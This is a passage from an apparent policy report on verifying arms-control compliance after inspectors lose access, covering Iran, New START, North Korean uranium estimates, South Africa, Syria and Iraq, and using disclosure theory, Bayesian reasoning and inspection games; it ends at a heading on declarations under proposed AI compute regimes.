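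Few people expected the Security Council to act, since Russia and China can veto any measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The sponsors' stated purpose was only to carry out a duty under the Statute that the Board had neglected for over a year.

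Iran had retaliated after earlier resolutions. After one in November 2024, it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it responded to the resolution of November 2025 by ending the Cairo agreement. Iran threatened to retaliate in September 2026 as well. But inspectors were at Bushehr three days after the vote, so the IAEA kept access to the one site it could still visit, though the referral did not gain it access to any others.

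In the November report, Grossi asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, without making full access the first step (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Iran left some room for further cooperation but ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

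## What can be learned without access, and how a baseline is rebuilt

A government that can no longer send inspectors falls back on *national technical means*, its own tools for watching another state without that state's help. Satellites are the best known, but the term also covers radar, intercepted signals and instruments that detect the shock of a nuclear test. The IAEA has no spy satellites and buys commercial images, as private analysts do.

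The United States and the Soviet Union relied only on such tools to verify the SALT agreements, and added declarations and inspections in some later treaties. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports knowing of no major violation that the combined system missed.

The two powers also promised not to obstruct each other's satellite monitoring. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in two-party treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such clause, so a member breaks no rule by building a roof over a construction site or moving equipment only at night.

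### What satellites see well and badly

Satellites are good at finding large fixed objects and dating construction. No IAEA inspector has been inside North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex since 2009. Even so, the agency could tell that work on an extension to an enrichment plant there began in mid-September 2026 and that the outside was complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

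Analysts can also often tell from heat whether a reactor is on, because a running reactor warms its building and discharges warm water. But *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Material Inventory*, which describes a computer model of the country's nuclear industry, warns that many operations leave no sign a commercial satellite can detect. Even when there is a sign, it is hard to extrapolate from the day of the image to the months around it. Traffic is even more ambiguous, as the vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels showed.

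Satellite images are least useful for determining what is inside a building. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) pointed out that North Korea's plutonium reactors are easy to monitor from above, whereas enrichment plants have few distinctive features. It also argued that a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was not an enrichment plant, but this was apparently wrong. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in an enrichment hall that analysts place at Kangson, and the IAEA now reports that an expanded annex there has started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

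A building can also change its use without changing much on the outside. North Korea put its first known enrichment plant in an old fuel factory at Yongbyon, which the IAEA's Director General had toured in 1992. The public learned of the centrifuges only in 2010, when North Korea showed them to a delegation from Stanford University. A satellite that passes over once or twice a day also has almost no chance of tracking small movable items, such as a cylinder of uranium that leaves in a closed lorry.

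### New START without inspections

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia is a good test of these tools, because Russia stopped cooperating but said it would respect the limits. From 2018 the treaty allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. On 28 February 2023, Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending New START, and the same day it stopped sending data and notifications. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks include Britain and France.

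The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own twice-yearly data from March 2023 and its notifications from June, calling both steps lawful countermeasures. They deprived Russia of information but did not lead it to resume its reports.

The United States lost confidence that it could rule out small Russian violations of New START, but not large ones. In 2020 the US government had found both countries in full compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) could no longer certify this for 2024. It still expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

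The doubt was about warheads because a satellite can count silos, submarines and bombers, but missiles with the same kind of nose cone may carry one warhead or several. The treaty had dealt with this through declarations and spot checks. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts had to tell them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and checked how many warheads it carried.

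The inspectors could do this at most ten times a year. That is few for a force of several hundred missiles, but the host had to declare every figure before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. If a state had falsified the figures for a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of selecting at least one of them. Falsification was risky only because the state had to declare figures that inspectors could then check.

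The loss was worse because Russia was so close to the limit. Its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, gave 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum. Two extra warheads on a single missile would have put it over, and no satellite can detect that. If Russia had declared 1,000 warheads, outsiders using the same satellites could have been much more confident that it was complying, since only a large build-up could have broken the limit. Outsiders' ability to verify compliance therefore depends on how far the holding is below the limit, as well as on the quality of their instruments. The State Department conceded that even full Russian cooperation would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number.

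The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for another year, but the United States never replied, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect, according to the Antiwar.com article *State Department Official*.

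More was lost when New START expired than when it was suspended. The expiry ended the treaty's own promises not to interfere with satellites or hide missiles from them. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* notes that it also ended the US government's duty to certify to the Senate each year that its national technical means were good enough to monitor Russian compliance.

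Outside estimates of Russia's arsenal have nevertheless stayed close together. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, including many in storage that New START never counted. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the figure perhaps closer to 4,400, a difference of less than 5 per cent. Some of this agreement comes from years of declarations, so it may not last as Russia replaces its missiles and the old data become less relevant.

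### North Korea's uranium

IAEA inspectors left North Korea in December 2002, returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of its reactor, and left again in April 2009. They have never inspected its enrichment plants. Published estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium therefore vary widely.

The range in the table starts with an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security (2015). Two later figures come from *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* by VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in treaty verification. The others are from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*, and Politis' *South Korea Says North Holds up to Two Tonnes of Weapons-Grade Uranium*, which quotes South Korea's unification minister.

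| Estimate | Highly enriched uranium |
|---|---|
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2015 | 100–240 kg |
| VERTIC, for the end of 2023 | 280–2,100 kg |
| VERTIC, for the end of 2025 | Up to 1,800–2,600 kg |
| South Korean minister, in Politis | Up to 2,000 kg |
| Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor | 700 kg |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | No firm evidence of production |

The last entry is more cautious than it looks. The same page estimates that North Korea may have enough material for 90 warheads. It puts the country's plutonium at about 40 kg, only five significant quantities, so 90 warheads would also require a good deal of highly enriched uranium.

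Estimates of North Korea's plutonium are much closer together than estimates of its uranium. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 66 to 81 kg of plutonium, about twice the panel's figure. The top of VERTIC's range for uranium at the end of 2023 was seven and a half times the bottom. Analysts believe all of the country's weapons plutonium comes from one small reactor, whose operation they can follow in overhead imagery. For uranium, they have to guess how many centrifuges the country has, how long they have been running and how well they work.

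The model in *Estimating North Korea's Nuclear Material Inventory* shows how these guesses build up. It simulates the flow of uranium from mine to finished material and takes up to 70 inputs, such as a reactor's power or a plant's opening date. Analysts give each input a plausible range, and the computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of results. The plutonium estimate includes only the one reactor, but the estimate for highly enriched uranium requires 48 scenarios, which vary in whether there is an undiscovered plant and when it opened, whether the centrifuges have improved, and how much enrichment goes into reactor fuel instead.

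The biggest recent improvement came from North Korean state media's photographs of Kim's visits to two enrichment halls, published in September 2024 and January 2025. The photographs showed newer halls packed more densely with centrifuges than VERTIC had assumed, and helped it choose between its scenarios. The lower end of its range rose from 280 kg to 1,800 kg, and two more years of production can explain only part of that increase.

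Experts can also disagree about what photographs show. In June 2026 state media showed Kim in another plant, which the IAEA matched to a new building at Yongbyon. One expert estimated that it held about 4,600 centrifuges in 28 cascades, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026). VERTIC's analysis, summarised in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, also found 28 cascades but about 9,184 centrifuges. The totals differ only because the first estimate has about 164 centrifuges per cascade and the second has 328. North Korea also chooses what to photograph, and it has a motive to look well equipped if it wants to deter its enemies.

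Because the amount of uranium is uncertain, so is the number of weapons. South Korean defence researchers estimated in late 2025 that North Korea had 127 to 150 warheads, while most other institutes estimated about 50 (Jung, 2025, *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*).

Russia's missiles are much easier to count than North Korea's uranium, partly because American inspectors had spent years checking Russian declarations, while nobody ever checked North Korea's centrifuges. Missiles are also harder to hide. A long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a very large truck, and its owner has to test it in flight, whereas a centrifuge hall can pass for a warehouse and its product fits in a storeroom.

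### How inspectors reconstruct the past

If a state lets inspectors back in, they can measure what it shows them within weeks. Establishing whether that is everything takes far longer, because they have to work out how much the state ever produced and then account for all of it. Specialists call this *nuclear archaeology*.

Rebuilding a baseline usually starts with operating records. A reactor makes plutonium roughly in proportion to the heat it produces. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon makes about 0.9 g for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so 300 days at 20 megawatts would yield about 5.4 kg. An operator who wants to hide some of this plutonium has to alter the power logs, fuel records and maintenance sheets so that they still agree.

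Enrichment plants leave physical evidence in the form of depleted uranium, or *tails*. All the uranium that went in must come out as either product or tails, and the same is true of the uranium-235. For a plant that used natural uranium, these two balances give:

P = W × (f − w) / (p − f)

Inspectors can estimate how much enriched uranium a plant made from the tails it left behind. If the plant was fed natural uranium, the mass of the product is P = W(f − w)/(p − f), where W is the mass of the tails and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and natural uranium (0.711 per cent). Suppose inspectors find 100 tonnes of tails containing 0.30 per cent uranium-235, and the plant made 90 per cent enriched uranium. It should have produced about 460 kg. If the state can show them only 300 kg, it needs to explain the 160 kg difference.

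The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the tails really contained 0.35 per cent on average, the product would have been about 404 kg. The 56 kg difference contains about 50 kg of uranium-235, or two significant quantities. Tails from different years differ in composition, and the plant may have lost or spilled some, so inspectors need many samples and good records to get a reliable average.

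Other forensic methods check the records against the equipment. Neutrons permanently alter traces of other elements in a reactor's graphite, so samples drilled from the graphite show roughly how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime, regardless of what was logged. Chemists can also date when plutonium was separated from used fuel. Separation removes americium, which then builds up again as one of the plutonium isotopes decays into it with a half-life of about 14 years, so the amount of americium gives the date of separation.

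Interviews can provide information that documents and physical evidence do not. A retired engineer may know why a power log has a gap, or where a plant sent its waste. Interviewers talk to people separately and compare their accounts with the documents. However, memories are poor evidence of quantities, and a witness who fears prosecution has reason to say little.

### South Africa from 1991

South Africa built six nuclear bombs from highly enriched uranium, started a seventh, and took them all apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It gave the IAEA its first inventory that October, and inspectors began checking it in November. The inventory listed the uranium but did not mention the bombs, which the agreement did not require South Africa to disclose. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme only in March 1993. The IAEA then added weapons specialists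 to its team.

The hardest problem was a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, which had produced the uranium for the bombs and closed in 1990. The government gave inspectors the plant's historical accounts and operating records and let them go anywhere at any time, within reason. The inspectors used the records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and compared this with the declared stock and the tails. At first there was an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235, but further work on the records and the tails resolved it. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

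That took about two years, which is fast for a plant with such a long history. But "consistent" means that any gap was within the error of the calculation, which can exceed one bomb's worth of uranium, as the example above shows. South Africa had also destroyed many technical documents on the weapons before it admitted to having built them, so inspectors could not check that part of its account against records. The IAEA did not reach its broader conclusion about the country until 2010, eight years after South Africa's Additional Protocol entered into force.

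### North Korea's 90 grams

In its first inventory, in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single run in 1990 from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the reprocessing plant and sampled its waste. Americium dating showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had handed over for measurement, so there had to be more plutonium somewhere, and probably more waste.

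The samples proved that the declaration was false but could not establish how much plutonium it left out. The amount could have been grams or kilograms, and American intelligence at the time thought there might be enough for one or two bombs. To get a better estimate, inspectors needed to examine the waste at the two sites they asked to visit in 1993. That request led to North Korea's first notice of withdrawal.

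Inspectors still had one good source of evidence, the fuel in the reactor. By measuring selected rods from known positions, they could have told how long the fuel had been there and whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. But in the spring of 1994, North Korea removed all 8,000 or so rods without letting the IAEA select and set aside the ones it needed. Although the rods still existed, nobody could reconstruct where each had been in the reactor.

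North Korea tried again in 2008, during talks with five other countries, and gave the United States more than 18,000 pages of operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant. According to press reports, American analysts found traces of highly enriched uranium on the paper, while North Korea was denying that it had an enrichment programme. The talks broke down that December because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples, which they needed to check the records against physical evidence.

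### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than a thousand people, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had listed. The checks on declared items succeeded, but Syria's declaration was wrong.

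From 2014, inspectors identified 26 gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration, and over the next 12 years they resolved seven. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes the other 19 as involving potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions. Inspectors could tell that the declaration was incomplete or wrong, but they could not find out what was true while Bashar al-Assad's government was in power.

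Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government promised to help. The OPCW had information about more than 100 suspected sites, in addition to the 26 declared ones. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 sites, taken 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and a second set contained another. That month inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack, as UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports.

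In June, Syria amended the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents (Arab News, *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. In early November, its inspectors found what they believe to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, so the list may grow again (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

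Russia, Assad's former ally, doubts the OPCW's findings and accuses it of dragging out the work to blame his government (The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026)). The new government does have an interest in exposing the old one, but bombs that inspectors have examined and watched being destroyed are still strong evidence that the original declaration was incomplete.

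Even with a willing government, the inspectors may never get a full account. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could check them, and the army is investigating. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. In March 2026, the OPCW had to withdraw its team for several weeks because of the war with Iran. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but its foreign minister said that Assad's government had hidden or destroyed others (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a 100 per cent accurate declaration (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

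### Why South Africa's baseline held up

South Africa had given up its bombs before the inspectors came and wanted the world to believe that it had. North Korea and Assad's Syria still had programmes to protect, so each new question from the inspectors threatened them. A government's motives can change quickly, as they did in Syria, but the evidence may not survive until they do.

South Africa's evidence was in good condition. The pilot plant had shut down permanently, so the total that inspectors had to account for was no longer growing. Its operating records and tails still existed, and inspectors could check them against each other. In North Korea, inspectors at first had revealing samples but too few records. Later they had plenty of records but no right to take samples. Syria's new government is offering both records and sampling, but after years of war in which papers were destroyed,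 sites were bombed and things were carried away.

Iran would be a mixed case. Inspectors would start with verified June 2025 figures for its enriched uranium, a better starting point than they had in South Africa, and could check whether the material in cylinders, tails and contaminated rubble adds up to the same total. That becomes harder the longer the material lies in bombed buildings. Inspectors have no such total for the centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021. Because making centrifuges leaves no tails to measure, they would have to rely on purchase records, scrap metal and the people who worked in the workshops.

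## What a suspension signals and what deters it

When a participant shuts out inspectors, other governments have to interpret the refusal long before they can find out what the participant did. Many people reason that a participant with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors in. Economists have formalized this argument, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

### Why silence can be bad news

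*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can show or withhold data about a product but cannot lie about it, perhaps because the law forbids it. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and so assumes that any missing data are unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by showing everything. The economist Sanford Grossman reached essentially the same result at about the same time.

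The same reasoning can apply to inspections. Suppose five states hold 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 kg of undeclared uranium, and observers know these amounts but not which state has which. If all five refuse inspection, observers will suspect each of holding the average, 20 kg. The states with 0 and 10 kg can improve their reputations by accepting inspection. Once they do, the average among the other three is 30 kg, so the state with 20 kg accepts as well, and then the state with 30 kg does. Only the state with 40 kg still refuses, so observers can infer how much it holds. Economists call this *unravelling*.

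To conclude that a suspension proves cheating, one has to accept five premises:

1. An honest participant benefits when others learn that it is honest.
2. It can prove its honesty, and others will believe the proof.
3. Inspections cost it little.
4. Inspections do not put it in danger.
5. It expects others to treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

Even a cooperative state has trouble proving that it has declared everything. Milgrom's strict result requires that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." In safeguards, the equivalent statement is that the declaration is complete, and inspectors can rarely confirm that no undeclared store exists. An honest state that gives inspectors full access may therefore still face suspicion, which reduces what it gains from giving that access.

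Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A state that chooses which sites to reopen to inspectors invites a similar inference about the sites it keeps closed.

Inspections can also expose commercial secrets, or military secrets unrelated to the treaty. And people do not always treat silence as the theory predicts. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), many players were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get very little such feedback, because they seldom learn for certain what a closed site contained.

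### When openness is dangerous

Inspections are not safe for a weak country if an enemy would attack it on learning that it is weak. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, modelled this as a game. A small power decides whether to try to acquire advanced weapons, learns privately whether it has succeeded, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. Some leaders of the big power would never attack and some always would. Opportunists attack if they know that the small power is unarmed, but hold back if they think it is armed and has a normal leader.

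An unarmed small power has a reason to refuse inspection, because doubt about whether it has weapons may deter opportunists. If every armed country displayed its weapons, refusal would reveal that a country had none. But an armed country may also prefer silence, since a big power might take a display of weapons as a sign of a reckless leader who would share them with terrorists, so both armed and unarmed countries may refuse inspection.

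In Baliga and Sjöström's model, tough demands for inspections always increase the risk of proliferation. The big power cannot credibly promise to leave an unarmed small power alone, so a small power that expects inspectors to expose its weakness has more reason to arm. The big power gains nothing from ambiguity about whether the small power is armed if weapons are so expensive that the small power would stay unarmed even when others could see that it was.

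### How much a suspension should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a suspension should change an observer's estimate of the probability that a participant is cheating. In an example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 participants cheat, so the probability for any one of them starts at 20 per cent. In calm conditions, half of the cheaters and a tenth of the honest participants suspend inspections. That makes 100 cheaters and 80 honest participants, so the probability that a participant that suspends is cheating is 100/180, or about 56 per cent.

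If a threat of attack or espionage leads 40 per cent of the honest participants to suspend, the group that suspends contains 320 honest participants and the same 100 cheaters. The probability that a participant in this group is cheating is then only 100/420, or about 24 per cent.

| Conditions | Cheaters who suspend | Honest participants who suspend | Probability of cheating after a suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
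| Calm | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Threat affects only honest participants | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Threat affects everyone | 90% | 40% | 36% |

How strongly a suspension indicates cheating depends on how much likelier cheaters are to suspend than honest participants. In calm conditions they are five times as likely, but under a threat that affects only honest participants they are only 1.25 times as likely, so a suspension is very weak evidence of cheating. Continued cooperation is also weak evidence of honesty. In the calm case, 100 of the 820 participants that do not suspend are cheating, so the probability of cheating falls only from 20 to about 12 per cent.

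There are too few real cases to estimate these rates, so it is better to look for behaviour that the threat does not explain. For example, fear of air strikes is a good reason for a state to conceal where its uranium is, but a much weaker reason to withhold any estimate of how much is left.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission, was responsible for these weapons, and the IAEA for the nuclear programme. Iraq hoped that compliance would end the UN sanctions, but it declared only some of its weapons.

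In late June 1991, Iraqis fired warning shots over the heads of an IAEA team, which still photographed hidden enrichment equipment. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, this inspection led Iraq to destroy its undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq got rid of much of what it had been hiding, along with the evidence that it had done so.

Inspectors had the most success reconstructing the missile stock. Iraq declared 48 missiles in 1991 and admitted a year later that it had secretly destroyed another 85. Inspectors dug up the remains and compared serial numbers with the supplier's list, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, which replaced the Special Commission in 1999. The inspectors accounted for 817 of the 819 operational Scud missiles that Iraq had imported. Chemical and biological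 agents had no serial numbers, and Iraq said it had also destroyed many of the production and storage records. It had poured some agents into the ground, where inspectors had little hope of measuring them years later.

Further confessions did not help Iraq much, so the premise that openness brings a benefit no longer held. In 1995, after a senior general defected, Iraq admitted concealing more of its past work, and inspectors became more suspicious. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) argues that new revelations made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted, but that continued denial also kept them in place.

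Iraq ended its cooperation in 1998, and no inspections took place from that December until November 2002. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of them. A presidential commission later examined this mistake in *Case Study*, a chapter of its report. Analysts had started from Iraq's record, including its failure to account for weapons it had declared. The commission considered their suspicion reasonable as a hypothesis, but found that they had come to presume Iraq had weapons and to require proof that it did not. Some treated contrary evidence as a further sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

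Satellite images made the error worse. From March 2002, analysts saw more tanker trucks of a type Iraq had once used to move chemical weapons, and inferred that production had restarted. But the United States had begun photographing suspected weapons sites more often, which may explain at least part of the increase. After the war, investigators found ordinary explanations for the activity.

The inspectors were more careful. Their head, Blix, reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (2003) that they had conducted more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and found no prohibited weapons except a small number of empty chemical munitions. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned that one "must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but did not rule it out. He repeated this warning in June, after the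 invasion, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003).

Bayes' rule supports this caution. Iraq's accounts would have had a gap whether it had hidden 1,000 tonnes of chemicals or destroyed them without keeping records. Inspectors already knew that Iraq had destroyed weapons without records, so the gap was weak evidence for either explanation.

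Searches that find nothing should reduce suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 80 per cent sure that hidden weapons exist, and a search has an even chance of finding them if they do. After one fruitless search the analyst should be 67 per cent sure, and after a second, independent one, 50 per cent. A poor search would lower the estimate less. The CIA eventually accepted this principle, writing in a 2006 review that at some point "the absence of evidence does indeed become the evidence of absence" (quoted in Arms Control Today's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*).

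In *Regime Strategic Intent* and the chapters that follow it, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had made more chemical weapons. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but could not document that it had destroyed all of them.

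Iraq did have something to hide, however. Its missile work accelerated after it stopped cooperating, and engineers drew up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. Saddam Hussein also intended to rebuild other weapons once sanctions ended. Governments that saw the end of cooperation as a bad sign were partly right, but they were wrong about the stockpiles, their main reason for alarm. A refusal to cooperate may be good evidence that a state is hiding something without showing what it is.

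Saddam also had reasons to leave doubts in place. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account that he rejected a suggestion to dispel them because he thought this would embolden his enemies. When Iraq did cooperate late in 2002, its history made its actions look suspicious. American officials intercepted an order to remove references to nerve agents and took it as proof of concealment. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* reports that a later Pentagon study found they were wrong, because the Iraqis were trying to remove traces of old programmes. In a talk based on Iraqi records, Braut-Hegghammer said the regime had much more trouble getting its subordinates to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised.

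Inspectors had verified nearly all of Iran's missing uranium before they lost access, whereas the figure of 1,000 tonnes for Iraq came only from comparing incomplete documents.

### A game with a third choice

If a suspension reveals so little, it is better to prevent one. Since the 1960s, game theorists have studied how to deter cheating on arms control (*Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In an *inspection game*, an inspector decides how to look for violations, and a participant decides whether to commit one. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that makes the participant choose to obey.

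An example with invented payoffs shows how the chance of detection can deter cheating. Complying is worth 0 to the participant, cheating undetected is worth 4, and getting caught is worth −6. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 4(1 − d) − 6d on average, or 4 − 10d. This is negative when d is above 40 per cent, so an inspector who reliably keeps d above that level will deter the participant.

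Cheating is harder to deter if the inspector decides each time whether a visit is worth its cost. Once the participant seems certain to comply, the inspector saves money by not visiting, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and always exposes cheating, a missed violation costs 10, and a detected one costs 2. The two sides reach a balance when the inspector visits 40 per cent of the time and the participant cheats 12.5 per cent of the time. If a harsher penalty lowers the participant's payoff from getting caught to −16, the inspector needs to visit only 20 per cent of the time. But the participant still cheats 12.5 per cent of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs. An inspectorate can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a fixed level of inspection.

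The basic game does not let the participant refuse inspection altogether. Suppose that refusing hides any cheating completely but is always penalised, because everyone can see the refusal. The table assumes that inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations if the participant lets them in.

| Participant's choice | Payoff if refusal costs 1 | Payoff if refusal costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and admit inspectors | 0 | 0 |
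| Cheat and admit inspectors | −5 | −5 |
| Refuse inspectors and cheat | 3 | −1 |

If the penalty for refusal is only 1, the participant will refuse and cheat. Better instruments cannot prevent this, because they only make cheating less attractive while inspectors are present. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 4, the whole benefit of cheating.

### Why partial suspensions are tempting

A participant can usually stop cooperating in part. If it needs only one building to cheat, the relevant penalty is the one for closing that building to inspectors, which may be close to nothing. Other governments may hesitate to start a crisis over one late visit or one missing camera, especially while inspectors still have access to everything else.

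A partial suspension also lets the participant offer to reopen the building in return for concessions while keeping the benefits of membership. North Korea did much the same for most of the 1990s, when it stopped short of withdrawal but accepted only some inspections. Inspectors cannot always recover what they missed, even though the participant can reverse its decision at any time. If the penalty ends as soon as the building reopens, the participant may have faced little punishment for a permanent gap in the record.

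### Protection by a great power

Penalties deter a participant only if it expects to suffer them. If a friendly great power would block a penalty of 5 four times out of five, the expected penalty is only 1, and refusing is again the better choice. Such protection can also prevent accusations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that when a violator has a great-power patron, other states tend not to invoke their right to demand a *challenge inspection*, a special visit to investigate a suspected breach.

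A participant can also try to buy protection. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam tried to divide the five permanent members of the Security Council and sought influence abroad by granting rights to buy Iraqi oil. Iraq earned more than $11 billion outside UN-approved channels, about $7.5 billion of it through trade agreements with other governments. By 2000 or 2001, it had escaped many of the effects of the sanctions. Governments can impose sanctions without the Council, but these have less effect if the participant can trade elsewhere.

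### Automatic or graduated penalties

One answer to this problem is for governments to agree on automatic penalties in advance, as Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear safeguards. A patron then has less opportunity to block a penalty, and the participant knows what penalty it faces if it refuses.

Iraq provides some evidence that heavy pressure can deter rearmament. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq held off resuming chemical weapons production because it wanted to escape sanctions or feared attack. It also judged that Iraq abandoned its biological weapons programme in late 1995 because discovery would have ruined its chances of sanctions relief. But the same pressure did not produce a full and credible account of Iraq's past weapons programmes. Blix thought that full cooperation in 1991 could have spared Iraq a decade of sanctions. Braut-Hegghammer's account suggests that by the time Iraq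 was ready to admit more, it had little reason to expect a reward.

Critics argue that harsh automatic penalties may drive participants out of the agreement. In the game above, suppose that a participant can also withdraw, losing 2, and then cheat. Its payoff from doing so is 4 − 2 = 2, so a penalty of 5 for refusing inspection will make it leave. The penalty for suspension can work only if a participant would lose at least as much by leaving. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993 after a demand for a special inspection, but it probably had plutonium to hide, so its case cannot show how an honest state would react.

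Harsh penalties also work badly against a participant that fears attack. If it expects inspections to reduce its security by 6, it will prefer to refuse them and accept the penalty of 5. Cheating then brings no further penalty, so its best choice is to refuse and cheat, for a payoff of 4 − 5 = −1. Reducing the danger from inspections to less than 1 would make compliance the best choice again, even with the same penalty.

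With graduated penalties, governments might start with a modest measure when a site closes, increase it while the site stays closed, and save the heaviest measures for evidence of weapons work. But each increase gives a patron another chance to object and a cheater time to finish. A small first penalty that takes effect automatically would avoid the initial argument and leave room for escalation. To encourage a return to inspections, governments would also have to lift the penalty once the participant had reopened the site and accounted for the time it was closed.

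## What proposed AI compute regimes would have participants declare

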